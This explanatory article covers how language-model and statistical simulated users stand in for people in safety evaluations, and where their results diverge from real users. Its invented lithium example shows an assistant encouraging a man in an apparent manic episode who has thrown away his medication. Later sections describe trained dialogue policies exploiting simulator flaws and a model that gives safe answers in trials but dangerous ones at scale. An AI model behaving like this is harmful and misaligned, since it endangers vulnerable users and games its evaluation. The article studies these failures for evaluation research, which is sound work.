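# Simulated users as stand-ins for people in safety evaluations of AI assistants

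## What simulated users are and what safety evaluations ask of them

A simulated user, or simulator, is a program that produces the user's side of a conversation with a computer system. Developers use simulators in place of people to train a conversational system or to test how it behaves before release. The practice comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for bus timetables. *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Pietquin, 2012) reports that researchers first proposed simulation to assess a system before release, and from the late 1990s also used it to optimise how a system chose its replies.

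Today the system under test is often an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The simulator is usually also a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Anthropic has run Petri, a testing tool built on simulated conversations, on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

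In an invented example of such a test, a tester writes a short description of the user the simulator will play. He is a 34-year-old man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, has slept three hours a night for a week, feels wonderful, and doesn't mention his medication at first. The simulator opens by asking the assistant for a schedule that would let him write a novel in ten days. The assistant gives him one with writing sessions that start at 4 a.m. The simulator replies that the schedule is perfect and he has so much energy that he has thrown his tablets away. The assistant congratulates him on feeling so well and moves the first session to 3 a.m.

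The tester fixed the man's age, illness, mood and reticence before the conversation began. This description is the persona, meaning the character, goal or condition that a simulator must play. The tester also fixed the length of the conversation and the question for scoring, which was whether the assistant noticed a possible manic episode and advised the man to speak to his doctor. The simulator and the assistant each generated two of the four messages during the run, so a second run would probably produce different wording, and perhaps a man who never mentions the tablets. Only the assistant's replies count toward the score, and in this run the assistant fails. The scorer is typically an automated grader, another language model that applies written criteria to the transcript. OpenAI uses such graders to check replies against its content policies.

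"Dialogue system" is the older and wider term for any program that converses with people, including assistants and timetable services. A dialogue system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from the state of the conversation. Engineers can write that rule by hand, or the system can learn it from data. A simulator also has a policy, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) defines as a function that takes the task, the system, information about the user and the history of the conversation, and returns the user's next action. In the example, the task is the novel, the persona supplies the information about the user, and each action is a message. The definition includes the system because people behave differently with different systems. Pietquin adds that they adapt to the strategy of the system they are using. A simulator that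 accurately copies how people treated an old assistant may therefore mispredict how they will treat a new one.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set up a language model as a simulated user. The researchers tell the model that it is playing a human user and give it an aim that the assistant never sees, such as getting a text rewritten concisely. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a special end marker or after five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of the real conversations in their data. The graders are given the aim so they can score whether the assistant served it.

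### Why testers simulate

Balog and Zhai compare simulation with two ways of testing on people. In a user study, researchers recruit participants and watch them use the system. Recruitment is expensive, and each new round of testing needs new people because participants learn and won't behave the same way twice. In a live test, a company gives the new version to some of its real users and analyses the records. This is cheaper per conversation, but the company has little control over what those users do and can't rerun past traffic on a later version. With a simulator, a tester can run the same persona against two versions of an assistant, as many times as the computing budget allows, and change one detail of the persona to see what difference it makes. *SimLab* (2025), a platform for this kind of evaluation, lists this control over user behaviour among the main advantages of simulation.

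Safety testers also use simulated users because a live test could harm the people who take part. Balog and Zhai warn that a poor system can leave users in a live test with a bad impression of the product, but an unsafe one might encourage a man in a manic episode to throw away his lithium. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a project that tests mental health chatbots, uses synthetic personas to avoid exposing vulnerable people to experimental systems. The same concern makes these simulators hard to check. Researchers can compare a simulator with volunteers who are asked to book an imaginary restaurant table, but it would be unethical to recruit people in crisis to talk to an untested chatbot.

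### Three uses and the realism each one needs

How closely a simulator must resemble people depends on what it is for. Many developers use simulators to train a system by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out replies and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Bernard and Balog (2024) state in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that a simulator used this way should behave as real users would in any given situation.

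Realism is a sensible goal for simulated users, but some early results complicate it. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman trained a physics tutoring program to choose between strong and weak feedback so that students would feel more certain of their answers. One simulator reproduced the mix of right and wrong, certain and uncertain answers in 130 recorded dialogues. Another gave those four kinds of answer with equal probability. In one configuration, the policy trained on the less realistic simulator met the target for certainty in 390 of 500 test dialogues, compared with 222 for the policy trained on the realistic one. About a quarter of the possible situations never occurred in the recordings, so the realistic simulator seldom led the tutor into them and the tutor learned little about how to handle them. The test dialogues were also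 simulated, so they don't show how real students would have fared.

Suh and colleagues did test their assistants with people, and their results favour more realistic simulators. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulators, then asked 283 participants to talk with the assistants and say which they preferred. Training against a role-playing language model had no detectable benefit, as participants preferred the trained assistant to the original in 51% of comparisons. They preferred it in 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages.

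A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants is better can use a less realistic simulator. It can be too polite or too talkative, and every score can be wrong, as long as the better assistant still scores higher. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulators on mathematics tutoring and document writing, using 909 conversations between people and language models. Ratings of assistants based on the best simulators had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is probably enough to tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for comparing two of similar quality.

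Predicting results with real users is more demanding, because now the scores themselves have to be right. Bernard and Balog give an example with two systems that succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator puts their success rates at 5% and 80%, another at 15% and 25%. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but only the second comes near the real figures. Bernard and Balog write the requirement as

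|M(CA, U) − M(CA, U\*)| ≤ ε

where M is the measure of performance, CA the conversational system, U the real users, U\* the simulated ones and ε the largest error the tester will accept. The choice of ε matters a great deal for safety. An error of five percentage points is tolerable when the success rate is 20%. If M is the rate of a harm that occurs in one conversation in 50,000, a simulator could meet the same tolerance while overstating the harm more than two thousandfold.

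A simulator that behaves more like real users can be worse at predicting their results. Bernard and Balog compared four simulators with a reference population of users for each of five systems. For one system, the simulator whose moves were closer to those of the reference users missed their success rate by 80 percentage points, while a less similar one missed it by 20. Across the study, the rankings of simulators by similarity and by accuracy of prediction were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. The experiment was small, its reference users were statistical models built from recorded dialogues, and its success labels came from a formula with hand-picked weights. The mismatch arose because the similarity measures covered only which moves users made, whereas success in the formula also depended on how patient and how well disposed they were.

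### Failure search and prevalence estimates

A safety evaluation can have either of two aims, and the reports that developers publish often mix them. One is failure search, which tries to find at least one conversation in which the assistant does harm. The other is a prevalence estimate of how often the harm will occur among real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the aims intertwined, because evaluators want to know both how a model responds under stress, in situations that hardly ever arise in real use, and which misbehaviours will occur after release and how often. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) draws a similar line within red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, between work that produces examples of bad behaviour and work that tries to quantify it.

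For failure search, the lithium conversation is already a success. The tester needs to believe that a real person could write those two messages and that the assistant would answer a real person in the same way. The finding holds whether one user in ten talks like that or one in ten million. An exaggerated simulator can even help, because it reaches failures sooner. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), for instance, crosses five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intents to make 30 simulated users, and presents them as a stress test that does not try to reproduce the full variety of real patients.

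A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low. Kaur (2026) quantifies this problem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an assistant does harm in either one case per 1,000 or one per 2,000. If 520 independent test prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the worse rate fall to 0.77 times their previous value, which is only weak evidence for the lower rate. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users send.

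Prevalence estimates depend on that assumption throughout. Sort all conversations into kinds, and let w be the share of real conversations that belong to a given kind and f the probability that the assistant does harm in it. Then

prevalence = sum of w × f over all kinds of conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If, for illustration, the same share of conversations were like the one about lithium, and the assistant failed in a fifth of those and never elsewhere, harm would occur in one conversation in 50,000 (0.0001 × 0.2). A test in which half the personas were manic would show harm in one conversation in ten, overstating the rate by a factor of 5,000.

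A tester who knows the real share can easily correct this part of the error by multiplying the failure rate among manic personas by 0.0001. Errors in f are harder to correct. Real people in that state may mention the tablets in passing, forty messages in, or in a joke. If the assistant fails with 60% of them but only 20% of the personas, the corrected estimate is still three times too low. Any kind of conversation that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is in real life.

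An AI assistant's results on difficult test cases can differ widely from its results in real use. OpenAI tested its October 2025 update on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen because they were likely to draw bad responses, and cautioned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". The share of acceptable responses on that set rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by about 89%. OpenAI estimated that the same update reduced failures in challenging mental health conversations in real traffic by 65%. Tests of this kind can even be wrong about whether failures will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Evaluations built from prompts that had caused trouble before correctly predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases,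 hardly better than chance. These test sets used selected prompts rather than simulated users, but a tester who chooses personas for their difficulty distorts the mix of conversations in the same way.

The simulator gap is any difference between simulated and real users, whether in what they say or in the results the assistant gets with them. When the outcome is common, such as whether an assistant books the right table, much of the gap may average out, because ordinary conversations supply plenty of successes and failures and researchers can check the simulator against volunteers. Rare harm arises in a small share of conversations, often with people who are unlike the average user and about whom testers have the least data. It may also go unnoticed until the system is in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives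 only safe responses in a small trial and then reveals dangerous information among billions of requests. This suggests that the gap matters more when the target is rare harmful behaviour. Yet a failure search needs only one genuine failure, and a crude simulator may find it. The central question is whether the gap matters more for rare harms than for common outcomes, and the answer may well differ between searching for failures and estimating their prevalence.

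## How early dialogue simulators worked and how they compared with recorded human dialogues

The first simulated users were small statistical models that talked to systems for booking flights or finding restaurants. Their designers could list every probability in the models. Researchers also had recordings of people using similar systems, so they could count the differences between real and simulated dialogues.

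### Intentions instead of words

A simulator can produce the user's side of a conversation as sound, as words or as intentions. Most early researchers chose intentions. At that level "Boston", "I'm leaving from Boston" and "er, Boston, please" are all the same action, which consists of a speech act (provide information), an attribute (city of departure) and a value (Boston). Such a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the variety of human language, as Schatzmann, Georgila and Young explained in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005).

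The choice also limits which requests a simulator can produce. If the designers have no label for requesting a window seat, the simulator can never generate that request.

### From single replies to whole goals

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical model of this kind in 1997. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring items, and their bigram model chooses the user's next action by looking only at the system's last one:

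P(user action | system action)

If people answered a question about their departure city 80 times out of 100, the simulator would answer it with probability 0.8. The model needs no knowledge of flights or restaurants, so it works for any task. But each reply depends only on the question just before it, so a simulated user can ask to leave from Boston and, four questions later, give Denver as the departure city. Using a longer history would help, but every extra action multiplies the number of combinations, and the recordings usually held too few examples of each to estimate probabilities for sequences longer than a pair. *User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, later described simulators that chose each action from features of the dialogue's current state, which encoded its whole history.

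The Levin model, by the same three researchers, allows only the replies that a designer would expect after each type of system action. When the system requests an attribute A, one probability covers whether the user provides it and another covers how many further attributes, n, the user volunteers:

P(provide A | request A) and P(n | request A)

The first number describes how cooperative the user is, and the second describes how much initiative the user takes. This stopped the simulator from giving replies that no designer would expect, but the simulated user still had no stable goal. Schatzmann and colleagues describe long simulated dialogues in which the user keeps changing the goal or repeating information.

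Scheffler and Young gave the simulated user an explicit goal, which was a list of attributes and values, each marked with its status. They mapped every route a user might take through the dialogue as a network and learned from recordings how often people took each one. Fixed rules made the choices that depended on the goal, so the simulated user stayed consistent. However, such a network fits only one task, and building it ideally requires a working prototype of the system.

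Pietquin's model keeps the goal and drops the network. It adds the goal to Levin's probabilities:

P(provide A | request A, goal)

Each attribute also has a priority, which sets how readily the user will give it up, and a counter of how often the user has already stated it. To represent impatience, the designer can make the user more likely to hang up as the counter rises. However, Pietquin set all the probabilities by hand and didn't check the results against real dialogues. In earlier work, Eckert and colleagues never trained the bigram model on recordings, and Levin and colleagues estimated only a few of their parameters from data. Scheffler and Young did compare their simulated dialogues with real ones, and found similar success rates and completion times.

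### The agenda-based simulator

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user with a goal and a plan for reaching it. The plan, called an agenda, is a stack of actions that the user still intends to take. The program first puts a goodbye at the bottom of the stack, then adds one action for each requirement the user must state and one for each fact the user wants to know. To produce a reply, it removes ("pops") one or more actions from the top. It can then add ("push") a new action onto the top for each item in the dialogue system's next message, and it deletes any actions that the conversation has made unnecessary.

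In one example, the user wants a bar in the town centre that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. The agenda therefore starts with seven actions.

| What the system does | Change to the agenda | Popped as the user's reply | Left on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | None | State "bar"; state "beer" | State "centre"; ask name, address, phone; goodbye |
| Takes the request for a wine bar and asks for a price range | Push "state cheap", then "reject: beer" | Reject: beer | State "cheap"; state "centre"; ask name, address, phone; goodbye |
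| Checks that the user wants a bar serving beer | Push "confirm" | Confirm; state "cheap"; state "centre" | Ask name, address, phone; goodbye |
| Recommends Murphy's on Main Square | Delete "ask name" and "ask address" | Ask phone | Goodbye |
| Gives the number | None | Goodbye | Nothing |

The system's second message contains a mistake and a question about price. The user corrects the mistake first and keeps the answer about price on the agenda until the next reply. A bigram user would not answer the question at that point, because it responds only to the system's latest action, which is a request to confirm the beer. The simulator pops a random and usually small number of actions from the agenda, which determines how much the user volunteers at once.

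The agenda also keeps the user on course when the system's message is irrelevant. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, consider this critical for training, because a learning system begins by choosing its actions at random. They also replaced hand-set probabilities with ones learned from 160 recorded dialogues. Recordings don't show what a person planned to say next, so their algorithm works out which sequences of agendas could have produced each dialogue and adjusts the probabilities to make the recordings more likely. To keep the calculation manageable, they grouped the system's actions into about 30 kinds of situation and the pushes onto the agenda into about 30 kinds of response.

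Their simulated users could add requirements during a dialogue but couldn't relax them. This meant they couldn't always reproduce the behavior of a real person, who might settle for a more expensive hotel when no hotel met their requirements. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues built a version whose users could change their minds after an offer. At 23 points, the program chose at random between reasonable options, with probabilities learned from real users. Even so, in about 41% of the recorded user turns, no combination of choices reproduced what the person had done.

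### What happened to misheard words

Real users of these systems spoke to a speech recogniser, which made many mistakes. In Schatzmann and Young's 160 dialogues, word accuracy was 75%, and the accuracy of the meaning the system extracted was 61%. A simulator that passes its intentions straight to the system leaves out these errors.

Some designers put a separate error model between the simulated user and the system, which changes a set proportion of the user's actions and may attach confidence scores like those of a real recogniser. Schatzmann and Young trained some of their systems with a 25% error rate and others with none. In their 2005 comparison, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young instead trained the simulators on the recogniser's output. If a caller said "Boston" and the recogniser heard "Austin", the simulator learned that the caller had said "Austin". This keeps some of the errors, but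 the simulator doesn't separate people's behaviour from the recogniser's mistakes.

Whether a simulation includes speech recognition errors affects which dialogue system looks best. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways for a system to check a destination. It can ask whether the caller wants to go to New York, or it can include the city in its next question and ask what date the caller wants to go to New York. The second way is faster, but makes mistakes harder to correct. If the simulation had no recognition errors, the faster method would look better every time.

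### The comparison with 697 recorded dialogues

The 2005 study systematically tested the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models on real data. Its 697 dialogues came from the DARPA Communicator project, in which people booked flights, hotels and rental cars using systems from AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University and SRI. The researchers trained the simulators on 90% of the dialogues and kept the rest for testing. They had to modify all three models because even this collection was too small to estimate a separate probability for every city or every possible goal. Each simulated user received a random goal from the training data, which supplied values such as the city. This made the bigram user more consistent than the original, because it gave the same city each time the system asked.

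The first test took each situation in the held-out dialogues and compared the simulator's reply with the person's. It scored them with two measures:

precision = 100 × correctly predicted actions / all actions in the simulated reply

recall = 100 × correctly predicted actions / all actions in the real reply

Suppose the system has misheard the departure city, and the caller rejects it and gives the right one. A simulator that rejects the city, gives a date and asks for a hotel has predicted one action correctly. Its precision is 33, because it produced three actions, and its recall is 50, because the caller produced two. Schatzmann and colleagues obtained these averages on the held-out dialogues:

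| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Levin | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Pietquin | 40.2 | 33.4 |

Restricting the replies to sensible ones helped far more than adding the goal. Even with the best model, six in ten simulated actions didn't match any that the real user took at that point. This figure overstates the simulator's faults, because two people can answer the same question differently. Even a simulator that reproduced the whole population perfectly would score well below 100. The study sets no threshold for realism on either measure.

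A simulator can raise both its precision and its recall by becoming less like the population it simulates. When Keizer and colleagues made their trained simulator choose the most probable option at every decision point, precision on held-out dialogues rose from 43.9 to 50.7 and recall from 36.5 to 44.4. But the Kullback–Leibler distance between the frequencies of real and simulated actions, which is 0 when the two match exactly, worsened from 1.42 to 2.41. The most common reply is the best guess for any single user, but a simulator that always gives it leaves out the users who reply differently.

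For the second test, Schatzmann and colleagues generated 150 complete dialogues with each model and compared their statistics with those of the recordings. None of the four original systems was available, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. Some differences between recorded and simulated dialogues may therefore come from the new system. To allow for this, they used the range across the four original systems as their target.

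The bigram model matched the recorded dialogues poorly. Its simulated user produced too many actions per turn and was so uncooperative that the system ended most dialogues before booking anything. This was partly because the model was built on the assumption that every system action triggers a reply, when people often say nothing in response to an apology. The other two models did much better. The average dialogue length for Pietquin's model was within two turns of the real average, and both models matched the distribution of turn lengths almost perfectly.

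### What the simulated users left out

Even these two models produced dialogues that varied too little in length. They also produced too few actions that the system couldn't interpret, which were labelled "unknown". Simulated users reached their goals more often than real ones but took longer. Schatzmann and colleagues suggest that real users are less patient and hang up when progress is slow. They also suggest that the real users consisted of a large group of novices, whose dialogues were long and often failed, and a small group of experts, who finished quickly. The simulators had no such groups. Special requests, such as for a window seat or rental car insurance, were much rarer in the simulated dialogues than in the real ones.

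Most of these omissions are unusually long or short dialogues and rare requests. One reason is that users differ, so a simulator built around one average user can match the mean dialogue length exactly and still miss most of the longest dialogues. If everyone hangs up with probability 1/10 after each turn, dialogues last ten turns on average, and 0.5% of them go beyond fifty. If instead half the users hang up with probability 1/5 and the other half with probability 1/15, the average is still ten turns, but 1.6% of dialogues go beyond fifty, about three times as many.

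Small collections of recordings make this worse. Something that happens in one dialogue in 1,000 has about an even chance of never appearing in a collection of 697. The "unknown" label also hides rare behaviour. Unknown actions were common in the recordings, and so were misunderstandings, but the label covered many different requests that were each unusual. A simulator trained on these labels can't distinguish a request for a window seat from a cough, because both are labelled "unknown".

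The goal-based models were also less convincing later in a dialogue, once users started changing their bookings or looking for other flights. The greeting and the exchange of flight details were fairly realistic, probably because they follow a routine. Pietquin's model did worse than Levin's on goal completion, although its goal was more explicit. The researchers thought the model was too rigid, because real users' goals change during a conversation and the model made simulated users less likely to mention anything outside their initial goal.

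### One score for a simulator

The 2005 comparison listed many differences but reached no overall verdict. *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations* (Williams, 2007) proposed a single number for evaluating a simulator. Williams argues that a simulator should predict how well a system will perform with a given population, and so compares the system's scores with simulated users to its scores with real ones. Bernard and Balog similarly require that the two results differ by no more than ε, but they compare one figure, while Williams compares the whole distribution of scores.

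The designer first writes a scoring function. Williams tested the method on a telephone service that connected callers to AT&T employees. A call earned 20 points for reaching the right person and lost 20 for reaching the wrong one or if the system hung up. It lost 5 if the caller gave up after the first turn, and 1 for each turn the system took. Let F₀(x) be the share of real calls that score below x, with ties counting half, and F₁(x) the same share for simulated calls. The normalised Cramér–von Mises divergence is

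D = α × √( Σ (F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ))² ), with α = √( 12N₀ / (4N₀² − 1) )

where the sum runs over the scores xᵢ of the N₀ real calls. The factor α keeps D between 0, when the distributions agree at every real score, and 1.

The recordings were of 468 calls from 40 people who were actually trying to reach someone. Williams preferred such callers to paid volunteers, who don't suffer the consequences when a system fails. One simulated caller was hand-written and always patient and cooperative. The other responded in different ways as often as callers did in the recordings. For instance, when asked for a name, it gave a first and last name 69% of the time, said something the recogniser couldn't handle 15% of the time and hung up 9% of the time. Williams ran each simulated caller with a perfect recogniser and with one that made realistic errors, and compared the results with 148 held-out calls.

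| Simulated caller | Divergence without recognition errors | Divergence with recognition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and cooperative | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Frequencies from recordings | 0.21 | 0.067 |

Realistic errors improved the prediction about as much as realistic callers did. The best combination was as close to the held-out calls as another set of real calls, whose divergence from them was 0.098. This is a strong result, although the simulator had the advantage of learning from calls to the same service.

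The measure is much less useful for detecting that a simulator never produces a rare disaster. Suppose a simulator reproduces the scores perfectly except that it omits the worst outcome, which happens to a small share p of real users. If the other scores are spread out with few ties, the formula gives a divergence of roughly p, or 0.01 for an outcome that affects one user in a hundred. Williams estimated that, even with 1,000 real dialogues, the divergences of two simulators must differ by 0.04 before one can rank them with 95% confidence. The measure therefore could not reliably distinguish this simulator from one that also reproduced the worst outcome.

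Callers with different experiences can also receive the same score. A caller who reaches the wrong person after four system turns and a caller who gives up after nineteen both score −24. Williams accepts this on the grounds that the designer chose the scoring function and should have weighted each failure properly.

### Asking people to judge

A more direct test is to ask people whether a dialogue looks human. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, gave 30 college students transcripts of conversations with a physics tutoring program. A quarter of the 180 dialogues came from real students. The rest came from three simulators that reused real students' recorded answers. The simplest picked an answer at random, whatever the question. The second gave right and wrong answers to each question as often as real students did, and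 the third also took into account how the student had answered the last question on the same topic.

The judges were poor at telling whether the student was human or simulated. Two judges rated each dialogue on a five-point scale, and their ratings matched only 23% of the time. Their answers were correct in 39% of cases, counting "cannot tell" as wrong, while calling every dialogue simulated would have been correct in 75%. Some judges relied on false beliefs, such as that people write longer replies than computers or that only a person would admit to not knowing an answer.

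Their combined ratings were more informative. The judges thought the student was human in 49% of ratings of real dialogues, 43% and 41% for the two better simulators, and 20% for the random one. Only the random simulator differed significantly from the real students. Every answer had come from a real student, so the judges could identify a simulator only by how well the answers fitted the questions and each other. The study shows that people can reject a simulator whose answers make no sense, but it gives little reason to trust them to detect subtler flaws. A judge who reads a dozen dialogues also can't notice that a rare kind of user is missing from all of them.

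### Why matching every statistic is not enough

Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, set out eight criteria for a good measure. It should test whether simulated actions have the same statistics as real ones and whether they form consistent sequences. It should also predict a system's performance with real users, assess the quality of policies trained on the simulator, and test whether the simulator can produce plausible dialogues that aren't in the recordings. For practical use, it should give a single number for ranking, be independent of any one task or system, and be calculated automatically. None of the 13 measures they compared met all eight criteria. Williams's divergence predicts performance but doesn't account for the sequence of actions, so a simulator can score well on it with unrealistic dialogues. The Kullback–Leibler divergence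 gives more weight to differences in the average than to differences in spread. A simulator with the right average but far too little variety can therefore appear closer to real users than one with the right variety and a slightly wrong average.

One measure in their survey, Rieser and Lemon's Simulated User Pragmatic Error Rate, does detect missing behaviour. It deducts a point for each action that real users sometimes take in a given situation but the simulator never takes. Missing a rare action lowers the score as much as missing a common one. However, the measure only covers actions that someone has recorded and labelled, and it doesn't predict how well a system will perform. Interest in such checks seems to have faded later. Coca, Tseng and Byrne (2021) remark in *GCDF1* that researchers had recently put little emphasis on automatically assessing the quality of the simulator.

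Using more measures at once makes it harder to tune a simulator to the test, but Schatzmann and colleagues warn that even a perfect match on all of them doesn't guarantee realistic dialogues. In their simplest example, real dialogues last n turns on average, and the simulator ends every dialogue after exactly n turns. Its average length matches perfectly, but its dialogues could still be nonsense. Measuring the spread of lengths as well would expose this simulator, but the same problem arises whenever two properties are connected in real dialogues and the tests measure them separately.

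Suppose that 50 of 100 real dialogues are short and 50 are long. Experts hold most of the short ones, of which 45 succeed, and novices hold most of the long ones, of which 5 succeed. A simulator also produces 50 short and 50 long dialogues, but 25 of each succeed. It matches the real dialogues in both length distribution and overall success rate (50%). A tester who relied on it would conclude that long conversations are no riskier than short ones, when real long conversations fail nine times as often. Testers could also compare success rates by length, but there are far more combinations of properties than anyone can check, and the recordings contain few examples of the unusual ones.

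All these comparisons also depend on recordings of people using a particular system. Williams concedes that, strictly, one can't claim anything about how good a simulator is for a new system without real dialogues from that system, but says a simulator that predicts well for one system will probably predict well for another. That inference is reasonable when the two systems behave alike. It is much weaker when the new system has learned its policy from the simulator, because that policy may lead to situations that never occurred in the recordings.

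## How dialogue systems learn to exploit their simulator

A system trained by reinforcement learning repeats whatever earns it the most reward. When a simulator plays the user, this may be behavior that works only on the simulator. Spoken dialogue researchers showed this in 2005 by testing learned policies on simulators other than the ones used to train them.

### How an error becomes a habit

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for every combination of a conversation state s and a system action a. The number estimates how much reward the system will collect if it takes that action in that state and chooses well afterwards. Training repeats four steps:

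1. In state s, the system usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries a random one in case it turns out better.
2. The simulated user replies, which moves the conversation to a new state, s′.
3. The system receives a reward, r.
4. The program updates the table: Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)).

Here α sets how much each new experience changes the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new state.

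A dialogue system can learn a worse method when its simulated user is more patient than real callers. Suppose a system earns 20 points for a completed booking, loses 1 point per turn and needs four details from the caller. If it asks for them one at a time and callers always answer, it scores 16. If it asks for all four at once and the simulated user answers in full, it scores 19, so training favours the single long question. But if 30% of real callers would hang up at that question, it would average only 13 points with them (0.7 × 20 − 1), compared with 16 for asking one at a time.

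An action that the simulator overvalues becomes part of the policy, so a trained policy relies on such errors more than an untrained one would. The more actions the system can choose from, the more likely it is that the simulator overvalues at least one of them. Undervaluing an action does less visible damage. If the simulated user hangs up on a good question, the system stops asking it and loses some efficiency.

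### The 2005 experiment

Schatzmann and colleagues used the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators to train systems to book flights. The system had to obtain the city of origin, the destination, the date and the time. Each of the four slots could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. In each turn, the system could request each slot, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly or leave it out. That makes 4⁴ − 1 = 255 actions without the empty turn, and hanging up was the 256th. The researchers blocked pointless actions, such as confirming a detail the caller hadn't given. The system lost 1 point for every action and earned 20 when all four slots were filled and confirmed. They trained each policy for 100,000 cycles, and training for a million produced no further change.

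To compare the policies with existing systems, the researchers used a slightly different score. It gave 25 points for each slot filled and 25 for each slot confirmed, and again took off 1 point per action. The bigram-trained policy scored 129.9 when tested on its own simulator. The best handcrafted system, from BBN, had scored 108.2 in its recorded dialogues with real callers. The policies trained on the other two simulators scored even higher than the bigram-trained one. Research groups at the time usually ended their evaluation here, once a learned policy appeared to beat the handcrafted ones.

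Cross-model evaluation means testing a policy on a simulator other than the one it was trained with. The policy trained on the bigram simulator scored only 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator.

The cause was that, in many states, the system only confirmed details implicitly. It repeated a detail back without asking a question, as a clerk might say "to Boston, then". The bigram simulator always replies, so the conversation moved on. The Pietquin simulator usually stays silent after such a remark, especially if the detail is right, as a person might. The system then went several turns without a reply and lost a point for each.

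Policies trained on all three simulators learned a second habit, which was to open by asking for all four details at once. On average, they requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that real callers faced with so many questions would be harder to recognise, cause more misunderstandings and hang up more often. None of the simulators modelled this, and cross-model evaluation among the three couldn't expose the problem because it detects only errors that the simulators don't share.

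In the converse test, policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin simulators still performed well on the bigram simulator, which suggested that a policy trained on a good simulator does not necessarily overfit to it. The bigram simulator was a weak test, though, because all the policies scored about the same on it.

The researchers also tried to check the policies without a simulator. They measured how closely the system's actions in each of 643 recorded dialogues agreed with a learned policy, and whether dialogues with closer agreement scored higher. The correlation between agreement and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained policy and 0.16 for the bigram-trained policy. This is some evidence that the best policy was sensible. It doesn't show how callers would react to four questions at once, because the learned strategies were unlike any in the recordings.

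### What happened with real people

In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) trained a policy on one simulator, then tested it on another and then on people. Their system searched for songs on a car's music player. They first recorded 21 people who believed they were talking to a computer, while a hidden human operator chose the replies. From these recordings they built two simulators, a reward formula based on the users' ratings, and a baseline policy that imitated the average operator.

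A policy learned on the simulator that explored more varied behaviour earned an average reward of 44 when tested on the simulator closer to the recordings. The baseline, which asked too many questions and once put 283 songs on the screen, earned −1,741. When 17 people used both systems in 204 dialogues, the learned policy earned 38 and the baseline −628. People also rated the learned policy higher, but its advantage in reward was 37% of what it had been in simulation.

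The learned policy's advantage shrank with real users mostly because the baseline did better with them than in simulation. The baseline's dialogues fell from 8.4 turns in simulation to 5.9 with people, while the learned policy's reward did not differ significantly between the two. Real users tended to give the most specific detail first, whereas simulated users followed a default order and mostly supplied only what the system had asked for. This slowed the baseline more because it asked more questions. The simulator's estimates were therefore about right for the learned policy but too low for the baseline. Participants typed their requests, so the test did not include the speech recognition errors that both policies had been prepared for.

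In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) compared the agenda-based simulator with a neural network trained to write users' replies from 1,609 recorded restaurant searches. They trained five policies on each simulator. The agenda-trained policies succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with their own simulator but only 45.5% with the neural one. The neural-trained policies succeeded in 96.6% of dialogues with their own simulator and 94.0% with the agenda-based one.

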